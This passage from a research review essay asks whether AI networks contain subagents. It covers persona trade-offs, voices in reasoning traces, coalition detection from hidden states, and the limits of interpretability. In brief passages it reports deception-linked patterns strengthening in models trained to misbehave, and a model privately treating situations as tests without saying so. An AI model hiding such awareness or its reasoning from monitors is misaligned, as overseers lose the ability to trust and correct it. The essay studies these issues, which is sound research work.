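Lee and colleagues argued that strengthening a friendly persona, Luigi, while keeping a model's behaviour almost fixed can also strengthen his opposite, Waluigi. Direct tests of this are hard to find, but related experiments mostly show one side getting stronger as the other gets weaker. When Vetter and colleagues trained models to misbehave, patterns linked to manipulation and deception became stronger, while those linked to the assistant's identity became weaker. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated one model's misalignment with 120 examples of secure code.

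*Personality Vector* (2025) describes a similar trade-off between opposite traits. Subtracting the vector for a high level of a personality trait lowered a model's score on that trait, and subtracting the vector for a low level raised it. But subtracting vectors also seemed to damage the model's ability to hold a conversation. Some of its answers to the personality questionnaire included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings".

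None of this refutes Lee and colleagues' theorem, which concerns training that mostly preserves a model's behaviour, because these interventions were meant to change it. A direct test would train two copies of a model to be kinder, one with a strong penalty for changing its output and one without, and check whether an unkind persona became stronger only in the penalised copy. Researchers would also need a way to convert the strength of a direction into a pooling weight, since the theorem is about weights.

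### Voices in written reasoning

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the result often reads like an argument. For *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to models not trained to reason this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another language model, judged the resulting texts. After allowing for length, the researchers found that DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart DeepSeek-V3 to ask itself questions and answer them, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective.

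The judge also estimated how many voices each text contained, completed a personality questionnaire for each voice and assigned every word to one of them. It found five voices in DeepSeek-R1's work on a chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how often the judge would find several voices in one person's notes, for example when a mathematician corrects herself by writing "Wait, that can't be right".

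For a causal test, the researchers used a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 patterns. They chose a pattern that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Adding the pattern raised its accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Random conversational patterns also helped, but only by about 4 percentage points more than random patterns of other kinds.

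Adding the surprise pattern also made the model check its results almost six more times per problem. Surprise may simply prompt a single reasoner to look for mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, checking, working backwards and setting intermediate goals account for slightly less than a quarter of the gain. The rest could come from the conversational style, or from useful habits that the researchers didn't measure.

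In another experiment, they rewarded a small model for correct answers and proper formatting. Self-questioning and conflict between perspectives became more common, although the researchers didn't reward either. Models that first trained on dialogues also learned faster than models that first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, one model was right about 38% of the time after training on dialogues and 28% after training on monologues.

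These results suggest that writing out a debate helps a model to reason, but they don't show that the debating parties exist separately inside it. One network produces every word of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, much as one novelist can write a quarrel between two characters. The training rewards the text as a whole, so no voice is rewarded separately for defeating another. Kim and colleagues found that adding the surprise pattern activated a wider range of patterns related to personality and expertise. But a pattern for financial vocabulary can activate whenever the text mentions finance, regardless of who is supposed to be speaking.

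A model would show evidence of separate parties if each voice had its own set of activations that preserved the voice's position while another voice spoke. Changing one voice's aim should then change that voice's later arguments, while the other voices should change only their replies to it. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the texts record a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

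A model's written reasoning can also omit things that affect it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one module to turn activations into text and another to rebuild the activations from that text. For Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without stating this. Counting subagents from written reasoning alone could therefore miss some that don't appear in it.

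### Coalitions in hidden states

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, look for groups among separate AI agents using the agents' internal activations rather than what they say or do. For each pair of agents, they measure mutual information, which is how much one agent's activations reveal about the other's. They then split the agents into two groups so that the mutual information between the groups is as small as possible relative to each group's total.

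Suppose agents A and B share 0.6 units of information, C and D also share 0.6, and every other pair shares 0.1. Separating A and B from C and D cuts 0.4 units, whereas separating A and C from B and D cuts 1.4. The method therefore reports A and B as one coalition and C and D as the other. Repeating the procedure within each half can reveal smaller groups. The method is called spectral because it uses an eigenvector of a matrix of these measurements to find the division approximately.

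In the main experiment, twelve small networks formed three groups of four, each containing two pairs. The networks earned rewards for choosing the same action as their partner and the rest of their group. The method's first division of the networks kept all three groups intact in four of five runs, and further divisions recovered all six pairs every time. In another experiment, two agents swapped groups partway through. Rewards soon returned to normal, but the method detected the new groups in all five runs.

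As a control, Berg and colleagues trained twelve agents separately, each to imitate one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time, so their behaviour suggested three coalitions. The method correctly found almost no grouping when each agent received its own random input, but the three groups reappeared when all the agents received the same input.

The control casts doubt on the main experiment, in which the members of each group received a shared target as part of their input. The networks exchanged no messages and each computed its activations from its own input alone, so any mutual information between them must have come from the shared targets. The method showed which agents had received the same information, and in this experiment those were also the agents cooperating with each other.

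Berg and colleagues also applied the method to a small language model, treating the names Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave in a prompt as the agents. When the prompts described two teams, the activations for the names split into those teams in all five runs. When the team labels contradicted the description of who worked with whom, the split followed the labels. This shows how the model represents people described in a prompt, but the researchers caution that it doesn't prove that a single model contains coalitions.

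To search for subagents within one model, researchers would first have to replace the names with internal components. The groups they found would depend on how they divided the network. They also couldn't easily give each component an independent input, because the components all process the same text. They could instead alter one component at a time and measure which others changed. This would also show the direction of influence.

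Even then, subagents can share information without sharing an aim. The tired worker's work and sleep subagents might both track the time, and the method could wrongly classify them as allies. A sensible first step would be to test the method on an agent whose parts are already known, such as Dulberg and colleagues' agent with four separate needs.

### How much of a network anyone can explain

A complete account of a network's mechanisms would settle many of these questions, but even very small networks are hard to explain. Researchers working with the Alignment Research Center believe they more or less fully understand a model with 32 parameters, but none larger (Hilton 2026, *AlgZoo*). They put substantial effort into a 432-parameter model and failed to understand it fully. The maze network is about 8,000 times larger than the 432-parameter model.

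Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. But knowing what each neuron responds to wouldn't by itself reveal a network's subagents. Mini and colleagues knew what their 11 channels tracked and still couldn't tell whether a cheese-seeking subagent was using them.

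Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable components, but it changed direction partly because models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Such partial methods might confirm that a network contains a particular subagent, if researchers know what to look for, but showing that it contains no others would require something much closer to a full explanation.
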